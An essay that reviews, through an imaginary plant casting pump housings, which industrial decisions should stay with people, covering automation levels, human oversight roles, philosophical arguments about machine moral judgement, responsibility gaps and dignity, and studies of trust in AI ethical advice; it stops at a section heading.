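# Which decisions in industrial AI stay with people: moral judgement, legal rules and the division of decisions between people and machines

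## Industrial decisions and who can make them

Industrial AI is the use of artificial intelligence to make, move or maintain physical goods, or to manage the firms and workers that do so. Manufacturers use it to inspect parts, schedule work, control plants and manage staff. A firm that installs such a system must settle which decisions the software may make alone and which a person must make. People who want humans to keep some of these decisions usually argue that machines cannot make complex moral decisions or that the law requires a person to decide.

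Early on an ordinary day in an imaginary plant that casts pump housings, a camera above the conveyor photographs a housing with a pore in its flange, and a gate pushes the part into the scrap bin. Later that morning, the vibration in a press rises above its usual range and the control software stops the line, while an operator with an override key watches from her desk. In the afternoon, someone calls in sick. The planning program assigns another worker to the night shift, and the shift leader glances at the new roster and approves it. Towards evening, a personnel manager requests a report that ranks the staff by output, reads it, and dismisses the man ranked last.

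People were involved to different degrees in the four decisions, though anyone in the plant might say of all four that "the AI decided". That is almost literally true of the housing, since nobody looked at the part. The operator at the press could have prevented the stop and chose not to. The roster went through the shift leader, who may not have thought about it. The manager herself dismissed the man and signed the dismissal, although software had counted his output and displayed his name where she would see it.

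### The steps of a decision

Engineering psychology, the study of how people work with machines, has tools for analysing such cases. These tools go back to Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. That work led to a scale of levels of automation, which later researchers applied to aviation and other fields.

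A decision has several steps, and a machine can take over one without the others, so a single scale of automation is too coarse. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. They offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, arguing that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

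At the scrap bin, the machine does all four steps: the camera gathers data, a neural network analyses it and chooses, and the gate carries out the choice. In the dismissal, the machine does only the gathering and analysis, but it does almost all of both. The manager makes the choice, but the earlier steps limit what she can choose from. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists six things that software can do with raw data on its way to a person: filter it, send different pieces to different people, combine or convert it, attach an estimate of confidence, check one sensor against another, and answer requests. Filtering can mean highlighting what seems relevant or keeping the rest off the screen altogether. If the worker with the lowest output spent three weeks training a newcomer and the report shows output only, the manager is free to decide but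 doesn't know about the training.

The council gives a scale of ten levels for the choosing step. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports to the person afterwards. It reports every case at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when the program selects the case for a report at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. The council warns that the levels are qualitative and relative, so level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4.

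Levels 5 and 6 differ only slightly in definition, but the change reverses the effect of a person's silence. Suppose a press is shaking badly enough to wreck itself while its operator is away. At level 5 it runs on until she agrees to stop it, and may be wrecked. At level 6 it stops unless she objects in time. Most engineers would want at least level 6 for this press, but hardly anyone would want it for the dismissal, where the letter would go out on Friday unless the manager objected on Thursday.

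Carrying out a decision has only two settings, by hand or by machine. The council applies this distinction only at the lower levels of the choosing scale. There, an inspector who accepts a suggestion to scrap a housing can throw it in the bin herself or press a key that opens the gate. At the higher levels, only the machine carries out the decision.

The council recommends less automation for decisions whose consequences are more uncertain and risky. In its air traffic control example, a computer may hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the effects are predictable and the risk is low. Instructions to a pilot call for less automation, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them wrongly. Scrapping a housing is like the handover, since the plant loses only one casting. The rule fits the dismissal less well. The consequences for the man are fairly easy to predict,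 but it is harder to judge whether he deserves them, and a rule based on uncertain consequences does not address that.

### Five arrangements for one part

Levels describe one step at a time, but managers more often think about whole arrangements. *Hybrid Intelligence in Next Generation Manufacturing* (Piller, Nitsch and van der Aalst, 2022) describes five such arrangements for organisations, each with strengths and weaknesses. The same pump housing can serve as an example for all five.

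In the simplest arrangement, a person decides alone. An inspector turns the housing under a lamp, sees the pore and rejects the part, or accepts it because she remembers that this customer machines the flange away. Piller and colleagues credit people with flexibility, the ability to work out what the objective is, and common sense, including where ethical standards are at stake. But the inspector is slow, may lack the technical means to judge well, and has her own biases.

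In the second arrangement, the machine prepares the information and the person decides. The camera circles the suspected pore and shows a score, and the inspector accepts or rejects the part. Her judgement checks a system that recognises patterns faster than she can. Piller and colleagues identify acceptance as the weakness of this arrangement, because people may resist a prediction that they cannot interpret, that violates a norm or that shifts gains and losses among them. An inspector who cannot see why the camera flagged a clean-looking housing may accept it despite the warning. She may also make the opposite mistake and follow the camera without checking enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

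The third arrangement swaps the roles, so that people supply the information and the machine decides. Inspectors sort several thousand photographs into good and bad housings. A neural network adjusts its internal weights until it misclassifies as few of them as possible, and from then on it classifies new parts and operates the gate. Piller and colleagues note that such a network can do quality control very well without any explicit knowledge of what makes a good part. People still control how the process starts, because they select and label the data. But the network also learns the biases in their labels. If the inspectors were stricter on Mondays, for example, the network will be somewhat stricter as a result. There may also be too little data.

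In the fourth, person and machine work on the decision together, and the strength of this arrangement is that each learns from the other. The inspectors correct the camera, and the network learns from the corrections. The software also compares the rejects with data from other workstations and, in the chapter's example, finds that quality errors at Station E follow a drop in temperature at Station A. The engineers treat this as a well-informed hunch. They devise possible remedies and test them on a "digital shadow", a data model that changes with the line, before anyone touches the real equipment. They are now asking why the plant keeps casting bad housings, rather than only whether a particular housing is bad. Piller and colleagues add that, in the long term, the machine's decision patterns come to shape people's strategies, which could be a gain or a loss. AlphaGo, the program that beat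 the best human players at Go, gave them new ideas for their own games, whereas satellite navigation has left many drivers less able to find their way without it.

Only this fourth arrangement is hybrid intelligence in the strict sense. People and machines must achieve better results together than either could alone, and must keep improving by learning from each other. The second and third arrangements are closer to what the chapter calls augmented intelligence, although the boundaries are fuzzy. The experts whom the Aachen group surveyed for the same book expected hybrid intelligence to extend to strategic production decisions by 2030. In 2022, however, Piller et al. still described it as more vision than reality for a whole production system, although their colleagues had shown it working for components and single workstations.

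The last arrangement is full delegation, in which no person takes part in the decision. The camera takes the picture, the network rejects the housing, and the gate opens. Piller and colleagues list its advantages as speed, scale, the capacity to process large amounts of data, and objectivity (freedom from human bias at the outset). Its drawbacks are that it is not always technically feasible and that distorted or incomplete data lead to wrong or biased decisions.

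The claim that full delegation is objective is hard to defend. A network that sorts housings without a person present usually learned to do so from pictures that somebody labelled, so the fully delegated gate and the gate in the third arrangement are much the same machine at different stages of use. The chapter itself gives a counterexample from recruitment, where a system that learns whom to hire from past careers and performance tends to leave women out, even if nobody is biased at the time of the decision. Full delegation does remove the individual inspector's bias on a given shift, which has some value, particularly where inspectors often disagree.

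### Who has the last word

The five arrangements can be divided into two groups by who holds final authority. In *human-centred decision making*, a person holds it and the system informs or advises. In *machine-centred decision making*, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. Arrangements in which a person decides alone or with prepared information are human-centred. Full delegation and arrangements in which people only supply the data are machine-centred. Collaboration can be either, depending on what happens when the inspector and the network disagree.

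Much of the literature uses "human-centred" in a wider sense, to describe design. The National Research Council uses "human-centered automation" for a design philosophy in which developers choose what to automate so as to make up for human weaknesses and use human strengths, involve the users, introduce the tools gradually and monitor the results. Piller and colleagues use the word for technology that adapts to the abilities, habits and preferences of individual workers. A reject gate that no one supervises could be human-centred in this wider sense if the inspectors helped to design it and it spared them eight hours of checking castings, but the decision making would still be machine-centred. From here on, "human-centred" refers only to final authority.

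Guidance for firms usually describes the person's position with three terms, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* explains. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect and can change it, as the shift leader does with her roster. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene, like the operator at the press. *Human in command* has a less settled meaning. AI Forum New Zealand uses it for people who shape how a system is used and evaluated over time, taking into account overall goals and the effect on society. In a narrower sense, which is more useful for sorting decisions, the system is only a tool and people decide when and how to use its results. The personnel manager is in command in this sense, because she could have ignored the ranking or never asked for it. No one holds any of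 these three positions at the scrap bin.

An arrangement with a person on the loop is machine-centred, however diligent and well trained she is, because the decision takes effect if she does nothing. Her job also consists mostly of noticing rare and unexpected events, which the National Research Council listed first among the weak points of skilled air traffic controllers. Piller and colleagues similarly argue that people who only monitor automated systems in factories are bored or tired and make mistakes as a result.

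It can also be unclear whether the person in the loop is making the decision. A paper on aviation automation from MITRE, an American research organisation, sorts systems by who decides and who acts. In its "decision support" mode, the system suggests, and the human decides and acts. In its "consensual" mode, the human concurs, but MITRE describes the system as the one that decides and acts. By that description, the planning program decided the night shift and the shift leader merely agreed. If the decision belongs to whoever has final authority, it was hers, because the roster would have stayed a draft without her approval. Both descriptions are accurate. A firm can write a person's final authority into a procedure, but no procedure can guarantee that she uses it in her daily work.

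### Two reasons that can come apart

Piller and colleagues give the usual moral reason for leaving some decisions to people, which is that a machine cannot entirely handle decisions in situations that need empathy, creativity or ethics. They offer little argument for this. They wrote when GPT-3 was OpenAI's newest language model, so their list of what people still do best, which includes empathy, common sense and adaptivity, needs checking against later systems. The legal reason depends on the text of a statute, a regulation or a ruling, not on what machines can do.

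Moral concerns and legal duties often coincide, as they do in human oversight of AI. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), reporting on a research seminar, describe oversight as a safeguard that should catch malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, such as discriminatory decisions. They also note that Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require it for high-risk systems. But a duty to oversee a system is weaker than a duty to have a person decide every case, and a firm that confuses the two may involve people too little or far too much.

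The legal rules on who makes a decision can also be completely unrelated to its moral weight. Suppose a safety regulation requires a named engineer to sign the release of every pressure-tested housing. The engineer compares the test result with the limit in the standard. The law reserves this decision for a person, although it has almost no moral content and a machine would make it at least as well. Now suppose a shortage leaves one batch of housings for two customers, a maker of hospital ventilators and a maker of garden fountains. A scheduling program that ranks orders by profit margin sends the batch to the fountain maker. That decision is morally serious, but there may be no law about who or what has to make it.

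A firm that considers only the law or only moral weight will therefore get some of its decisions wrong. If it reserves for people only what the law requires, it will keep the signature but let a machine decide about the ventilators, while going by moral weight alone will lead it to break the law by handing the signature to a machine. Better machines would weaken the moral reason, at least in the form that rests on what machines cannot do, but the legal reason would still apply until a legislature or a court changed the rule.

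## Arguments that machines cannot make moral decisions

Philosophers who deny that machines can make moral decisions give four main reasons: nobody can write morality down as rules, machines do not understand or care, machines cannot answer for what they do, and people are entitled to a human decision in some matters. Each reason could be wrong even if the others are right, and each would leave different decisions to people. Much of the literature is about autonomous weapons, so some premises that seem obvious in war need to be re-examined before they are applied to factories.

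One example can illustrate all of these arguments. In the imaginary plant that casts pump housings, a press trims surplus metal off each casting. A hinged guard keeps the worker's hands out while the blade falls, and a switch should prevent the press from closing unless the guard is shut. One afternoon the switch starts to fail, and about once in 200 cycles it signals that the guard is shut when it is open. A mechanic can replace it in the morning. But tonight's 600 housings are spare parts for a hospital's dialysis pumps, and the hospital will have to postpone treatments if the delivery is late. The control software can stop the line or keep it running.

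Part of the decision is arithmetic. In 600 cycles, the press will close about three times with the guard open. If the worker's hand is under the blade one in every thousand of those times, the risk of an injury tonight is about three in a thousand. The calculation does not settle whether anyone may impose that risk on her for the sake of the patients. Nor does it settle whether it matters that she agreed, or that she agreed because her contract ends on Friday. In a real plant, safety law might well forbid running the press. Philosophers dispute whether a machine could settle the matter if the law left it open.

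### Morality without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser put forward the argument from rules in a 2015 paper against autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, reduces it to three lines, which carry over to other machines:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules.
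2. People cannot write moral judgement down in this way.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The three philosophers focus mainly on the second premise. They rely on writers such as John McDowell, who in 1979 agreed with Aristotle that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". McDowell thought that however carefully someone drafts a code, applying it mechanically will look wrong in some case. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that general principles play no part in moral judgement, which always fits the particular case. Even philosophers who favour principles mostly accept that applying them takes judgement.

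"Never run a press with a faulty guard" is a good rule, but someone might add "unless patients will suffer", and would then need to add "but not if the hospital has spares", followed by conditions about workers who volunteer and why they do so. Véliz (2021) gives a similar example in *Moral zombies*. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and would then need an exception for vaccinating children. Véliz thinks such a machine would still be following a stand-in for morality and would go wrong in situations for which nobody had added an exception.

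But a learning system does not need the rules. As Danaher replies, engineers can give it many sample cases and a statistical procedure for drawing its own principles from them. The neural network at the plant's reject gate already works this way. Since Danaher wrote in 2015, language models have begun to discuss dilemmas like the one at the press in ordinary prose, although nobody has written them a complete moral code. Experiments can test how well they do this.

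A defender could answer that a trained network is also a set of rules, just a very long one made of numbers. That saves the first premise but leaves the second without support, because McDowell's claim was about codes that one person could draw up and another could apply without moral insight. It does not show that a function with billions of adjustable numbers could not match a sensible person's judgements. Both premises look true only if "rules" means something different in each. Véliz remarks that morality seems to be more a matter of know-how than of knowing facts. This fits the reply to her argument better than it fits her conclusion, because a trained network has something like know-how without explicit knowledge.

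In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) tries to rebuild the argument against learning systems in particular, using Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Passamonti formalises moral problems as "algorithmic moral questions" and argues that, because of the halting problem, machines that infer their principles from the bottom up cannot reproduce human moral reasoning. Turing's theorem gives little support to this conclusion. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but engineers can often prove that a particular program finishes. They can also make a controller finish by giving it a two-second limit and a default action, such as stopping the press. People's moral deliberations aren't guaranteed to finish either, and people use deadlines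 to end them.

Part of the argument still holds as a concern about the training examples. Suppose the plant's records show forty evenings on which a shift leader let a press run with a bad switch and nobody got hurt. A network trained on them will learn to keep the press running. The records contain what people did, or at best what they approved of, and Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, points out that majorities have been wrong, for instance about slavery. He also claims that there is no corpus of ethical truths to train a machine on, because the value of moral advice depends on who gives it and on the life that person has led. This claim is harder to accept, because Sparrow also holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers. If they do, some collections of answers must be better than others, even if nobody can certify the best one.

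Another worry is that unusual cases may look ordinary in the data. The switch, the order and the odds may be the same on two evenings, but on one of them the worker has just asked to go home because she is exhausted. If nobody records tiredness, the network cannot take it into account. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) tests the prospects of machine morality by looking at moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing such details, which plausibly underlies any capacity to do the right thing reliably. People miss things too, so the difference is one of degree, but firms still have reason to be careful with cases unlike those in their records.

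The limits of rules do not imply that people should decide case by case. Francis and Karhu, in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, reject the idea that we ought to program a machine to do whatever a person ought to do in the same situation. One of their reasons is that people can know in advance how the machine will behave, and this knowledge can affect what they do. If everyone knows that the press always stops when the switch fails, the maintenance crew will keep spare switches and the sales staff will be slower to promise a delivery by morning. If everyone knows that hospital orders override the switch, staff will start labelling other orders as hospital orders. It could therefore be right to program the press to stop even if a shift leader ought to keep it running on this particular night.

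### Doing right without caring

Suppose a machine always gave the answer that a good person would give. Many philosophers would still deny that it had made a moral decision:

1. Making a moral decision means acting for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that understands and cares about what is at stake can act for moral reasons.
3. Machines neither understand nor care.
4. Therefore, machines cannot make moral decisions.

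Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew a related distinction between deciding and choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Deciding is a calculation that a programmer can eventually hand to a machine. Choosing takes judgement, which he thought computers lack. Calculating that tonight's risk is three in a thousand and comparing it with a limit is deciding, but somebody had to choose the limit.

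Purves, Jenkins and Strawser use the argument as their second objection to autonomous weapons, which covers machines that make decisions as well as humans do. They rely on just war theory, which requires soldiers to act with the right intention. Factory work has no comparable tradition. The three philosophers also accept that their objection can be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

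Véliz argues that moral agency requires feeling. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and protect the weak, but would feel no pity or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms, which resemble people only in some tasks, cannot be moral agents either. In Véliz's view, one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. A being that feels nothing values nothing, and so cannot act for moral reasons. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. The control software at the press, for example, might list "injury to hand" with a weight of 900 and "late delivery" with a weight of 40.

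Véliz thinks more intelligence alone would not enable machines to make moral decisions. She points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments, yet feel no remorse. She admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks, but she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms can feel.

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of moral problems. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to do no more, his father will probably die and the father's organs can save three people. Otherwise his father will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well. Sparrow compares him with a man who uses an app to calculate mortgage interest and another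 who takes an engineer's advice about a noisy car, and argues that only Adam seems shallow. Anyone could do the interest calculation for the borrower, but no adviser can take over Adam's decision, and any remorse will be his. Sparrow struggles to imagine a machine with a life that guilt could ruin, so he thinks no moral decision could be a machine's own in this sense.

If machines cannot make moral decisions, the software at the press is not making one, which weakens the argument as a reason to keep decisions away from machines. Sparrow accepts this, saying that designers or users do all the ethics and are responsible for what the machine does, even in situations they did not anticipate. On this view, the engineer who typed in the weights of 900 and 40 settled the moral question months ago. The argument therefore gives a firm more reason to find out who settled the question, and whether they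 had considered a night like this one, than to forbid the software. But Sparrow adds that, where the ethical stakes are high enough, such responsibility may be a strong reason not to use AI.

The worker at the press may not care much whether a decision is made for moral reasons. She wants to keep her fingers, and the patients want their dialysis. Danaher uses invented figures to compare a soldier with a machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and makes mistakes in the field, so he selects the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The machine cannot use moral reasons at all, but it errs only 5 per cent of the time. If these figures were true, it would be hard to tell people in the line of fire that they should prefer the soldier. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) adds that real soldiers may act for wrong reasons, which a machine cannot do, and concludes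 that motives alone are a reason to prefer a soldier only if the soldier is idealised. A shift leader might likewise keep the press running because of a bonus, or because she dislikes the worker. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also considers the case made by Purves and his colleagues unsound.

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that behave ethically. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes three levels that such machines might reach. A tool such as a search engine has only operational morality, meaning that its engineers have built their values into it. An assistant with functional morality detects ethically relevant features of its surroundings and adjusts its actions by fixed rules. A full artificial moral agent could reflect on its behaviour and argue about it. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who coined the term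 "artificial moral agent", also wrote about functional morality. A firm that only wants acceptable behaviour from an industrial press could stop at that level.

Some machine ethicists welcome the absence of full moral agency in machines. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say they do not want machines to be able to act unethically, and want the blame for a machine's bad behaviour to fall on its designers and builders. They would keep people in the loop where there is no agreement about the ethics. By that test, a person would make the decision about the press, since decent people would disagree about it. Poulsen would let machines make ethical decisions only in limited situations that people have fixed beforehand.

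Dignum also describes arranging the surroundings so that the dilemma never arises. The plant could fit a second switch to the guard and keep a stock of parts for hospitals. She mentions random choice as well, on the theory that a machine facing two wrongs need not deliberately pick one. That would be a poor solution at the press, because a crushed hand and a postponed treatment are not equal wrongs, and the worker could fairly object to leaving the choice to chance.

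Véliz gives two replies to those who would settle for good behaviour. A substitute for moral judgement may fail in new situations, and calling machines moral agents gives their builders an excuse. The risk of failure concerns performance, so tests can help to assess it. Lack of feeling is a different kind of objection. Graff observes that critics of moral machines do not always make clear whether they deny only full moral agency or functional morality too, and lack of feeling counts directly only against full agency. Still, people sometimes want the right motive as well as the right behaviour, as after an accident, when the worker may want somebody to be sorry.

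### Who answers for the injury

People have traditionally held the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines upset this practice. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour.
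3. The machine cannot answer for its behaviour either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that it does.

A responsibility gap arises when a machine's decision causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias gives society two options. It can stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. He does not conclude that people should take such decisions back. To conclude that only a person may make a decision, one must also assume that nobody should leave a serious decision where no one will answer for it.

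Berber and Srećković (2023), in *When something goes wrong*, explain why it is so hard to predict what a neural network will do. Engineers do not directly control what it learns in training. Information may have something like a hundred million paths to take between layers, far too many for anyone to follow. Many systems can also give different outputs for the same input. This variation matters less in a factory, where engineers can often freeze a network after training and remove the randomness, but freezing it does not make it easier to see why it gives a particular answer. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias argues that the less people can control or intervene in a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Because this claim is a matter of degree, it is easier to believe than an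 absolute claim that nobody can predict these systems in principle.

Firms, however, have long been responsible for things they do not fully control. A boiler can burst for reasons no one could have foreseen, and a new employee is less predictable than most software. Sparrow notes that under strict liability, legal responsibility that does not depend on fault, people may be held responsible for what others do. Whether a responsibility gap remains depends on what the injured person wants from whoever is held responsible. Suppose a network trained on the plant's records controls the press and keeps the line running, and the blade cuts off two of the worker's fingers.

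An injured worker will need money. If the law makes the firm pay her whether or not anyone was at fault, there is no gap in liability. Berber and Srećković reject no-fault compensation because they think it leaves too much room for abuse. A firm might, for example, come to treat injuries as a running cost. That is an objection to low compensation, and higher payments or inspections could partly meet it. They also reject informed consent as a solution. A worker's consent would not be worth much if she would lose her job by refusing to sign.

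She will also want to know why the press kept running, and the firm may be unable to explain this fully. Engineers can build a second model to explain the first, but Berber and Srećković point out that the second model performs different calculations and that nobody can determine how far it departs from the original. Other questions do have answers, such as who knew about the switch, who put a learning system in control of a blade, and what tests they ran.

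Blame is the hardest of the three. Matthias has a point, because the engineer could not have predicted what the network would do on this particular evening. But she could predict that it would sometimes be wrong, and people can blame her if she put it in charge of a blade anyway. There is no responsibility gap when somebody took a foolish risk, but there is one if everyone took care, the tests went well, and the network failed for a reason no one could have found. If a shift leader had made the same mistake, the worker might have blamed her, but when the network makes it, the worker can only put it down to bad luck. Some people will see that as a loss, while others will think that a plant with fewer accidents and fewer people to blame is better.

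*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) reports that most critics who have considered the matter believe a human being must always be responsible for what machines do. For them, the difficulty is to use AI so that people can still be held responsible, but not for things they could not control, as happens when the nearest operator is blamed. A firm can address much of this difficulty before it switches the system on. It can name the engineer who approves the use of the network at the press, give her the authority to refuse, and record what she knew. These steps would close most of the gap in responsibility without requiring a person to decide each case.

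### A claim to a human decision

The dignity argument does not depend on mistakes at all:

1. When a decision may change a person's life, respect for her requires that someone recognise her as a fellow moral being and take on the weight of the decision.
2. A machine cannot do this, however accurate it is.
3. Therefore, a person must make such decisions.

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, makes this kind of argument about doctors, judges and citizens, who already have duties to the people affected. She uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge who reports a sentence calculated by software, without making it her own, denies the defendant this respect, even if human experts would have reached the same result. Susienka also objects that such software assesses people by their postcodes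 or their parents' actions, so they get a report on people like them instead of a judgement about their own case. She also thinks that people who hand over decisions harm themselves, because they lose capacities for judgement and stop asking whether the rules they apply are good.

Her examples do not include factories, but an employer also has duties to a worker, so the argument extends fairly naturally to the press. If the plant is to run it tonight, somebody should go to the worker, tell her about the switch, ask whether she is willing, and accept a refusal. If she just sees "continue" on a screen, the firm is treating her as a part of the press. The patients are in a different position because, although they may have more at stake, the plant's only connection with them is a purchase order, and nobody will explain the decision to them whether a person or a machine makes it. It also matters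 which way the decision goes. If the software stops the line, the worker faces no risk from the blade, and she would have little reason to complain that no person took moral responsibility for protecting her.

Susienka goes too far when she says that probability gives no information about an individual case. A worker who learns that the switch fails once in 200 cycles knows something useful about her own risk that evening. People also judge others by type, often with less information than a machine has.

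A more serious problem is that a human decision may also lack respect. The shift leader who approved the roster at a glance gave no recognition to the workers on it. The personnel manager dismissed the man at the bottom of a list, and he might struggle to say what her signature added. A biased manager can do worse, since she can despise him. Susienka concedes part of this, allowing that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine and that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered. If recognition is what matters, requiring a human to decide makes it possible but does not guarantee it. The firm would also have to give the person deciding time, the relevant facts and the freedom to reach a different answer.

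The legal scholar Aziz Huq is better described as a critic of a right to a human decision than as an advocate, as Susienka cites him. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq examined several possible grounds for the right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and found that none of them justifies it in general. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. A system is well calibrated if its risk estimates match what happens, so that of a thousand evenings with an estimated risk of three in a thousand, about three end in injury. Huq's proposal does not fully answer Susienka, whose argument does not depend on accuracy, but it might protect the worker better than having a person glance at the machine's decision and sign it.

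The philosopher James Moor asked in 1979 whether there are decisions that computers should never make. He thought the answer depended mostly on evidence about how well computers and people decide, but he believed people should choose our basic goals and values themselves. On that view, software could calculate the risk at the press and even stop the line, but people would have to decide how much risk to a hand is acceptable for a night of dialysis. Moor was much more hopeful about computers than Weizenbaum, but both would leave nearly the same decisions at the press to people.

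### What each argument would keep with people

The arguments from rules and from moral reasons, if sound, would reserve all moral decisions for people. These include the decisions about the press, the dismissal and the scarce batch of housings that the ventilator maker and the fountain maker both need, as well as many others, because few decisions have no moral side. Sparrow includes medical diagnosis, where software has to balance missed illnesses against over-diagnosis. The reject gate has to strike a similar balance between scrapping sound housings and shipping cracked ones. A firm that had a person decide every such case would have little use for the machine. It could instead have people set the limits and the weights, but on Sparrow's account those people would already be making the moral decisions.

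Under the responsibility-gap argument, people would keep only the decisions for which no one would answer if a machine made them. A firm can shorten that list by naming in advance who is responsible and by not using learning systems for jobs that a simple switch can do. An engineer who wires a press to stop whenever two switches disagree can predict what it will do and answer for it, but she could not do so for a network trained on forty evenings when nothing happened to go wrong.

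The dignity argument would reserve for humans only decisions about people. The clearest example is the dismissal, where the man at the bottom of the ranking has a claim to a human decision. Asking the worker to stay at the press is another. The argument does not cover the decision about the batch of housings, so the patients who need the ventilators have no such claim, although a bad choice there could do more harm than either of the others.

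## Tests of moral judgement in AI, and what people do when they delegate

Some premises of the moral arguments are claims about how people and machines behave, which experiments can test. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether the public would accept a machine's moral decisions, how good language models' moral answers are, and whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. They did most of this work outside factories, so applying the results to a plant takes some care.

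### Would people accept the decision?

In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies of machines that make moral decisions in driving, medicine, law and war. People objected to such machines even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray tried several remedies, such as limiting the machine to giving advice, but found the aversion hard to remove. They attributed it partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier research for the same explanation of people's reluctance to entrust moral decisions to AI.

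Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, let people explain their views at length. The researchers, mostly from Google and the market research firm Ipsos, held five three-hour workshops in late 2019, two in Germany and one each in Finland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each workshop had twelve participants and began with an introduction to machine learning. Participants then discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. In each case they chose between a more accurate system and one that offered more explanation, appeal or oversight.

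The participants thought AI well suited to decisions with clear criteria. If a camera has photographed a car in a no-parking zone, one of them said, no human judge is needed. They objected to AI when a decision depended on fairness or on something hard to specify, such as whether an applicant would fit into a team. Complexity alone was not an objection, since some would let a machine fly an aircraft. One German participant saw no point in using AI for questions on which people cannot agree. The machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson set a similar limit.

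People wanted what Woodruff and her colleagues call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. In the pump-housing plant, a worker whose child is ill can ask the shift leader to swap her night shift even if the planning program has no field for sick children. Another German participant worried about every employer using the same software. An applicant rejected by one firm can now try another with different criteria, but with shared software a thousand applications would all get the same answer.

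Discussion groups with sixty people cannot show how common these views are in any country, and Woodruff and colleagues warn against generalising. Of the four cases, only applicant screening resembles a decision in an industrial firm. The workshops also took place three years before ChatGPT, when it was natural to describe AI as capable only of black-and-white judgements. A language model can write fluent paragraphs about whether an applicant will fit into a team, and people who have read such paragraphs may judge differently.

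Some evidence suggests that such judgements can shift. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, published in 2026, found that people's trust in an AI's ethical advice depends on how good the advice is and on whether they know its source. Part of the aversion may therefore be to the label "AI" rather than the advice itself. But people can ignore advice, so someone who would happily ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague might still object if a chatbot fired him.

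### Ratings of moral advice

Several studies have asked people to compare a model's moral answers with a human's. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults explanations of why certain acts were right or wrong, without saying who had written them. GPT-4 had written some of the explanations and university students had written the rest. Participants rated GPT-4's higher. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to this study, attributes the result to style. GPT-4 writes more polished prose than students answering a questionnaire, and readers may mistake that polish for moral insight.

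Danica Dillion and her colleagues chose a more demanding comparison. They had GPT-4o write advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to Scientific American, 900 evaluators recruited online found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder reports that the two did not differ significantly in nuance. Writing quality is less likely to explain this result, because Appiah writes well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus nevertheless told Scientific American to be sceptical of such studies because the column's questions are so difficult.

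The evaluators saw only the finished answers, so they could judge whether the advice read well and agreed with their own views, but not whether the model would have given the opposite advice if the reader had worded the letter differently. To test that, researchers need to put the same dilemma to a model in several forms.

### The same dilemma in different words

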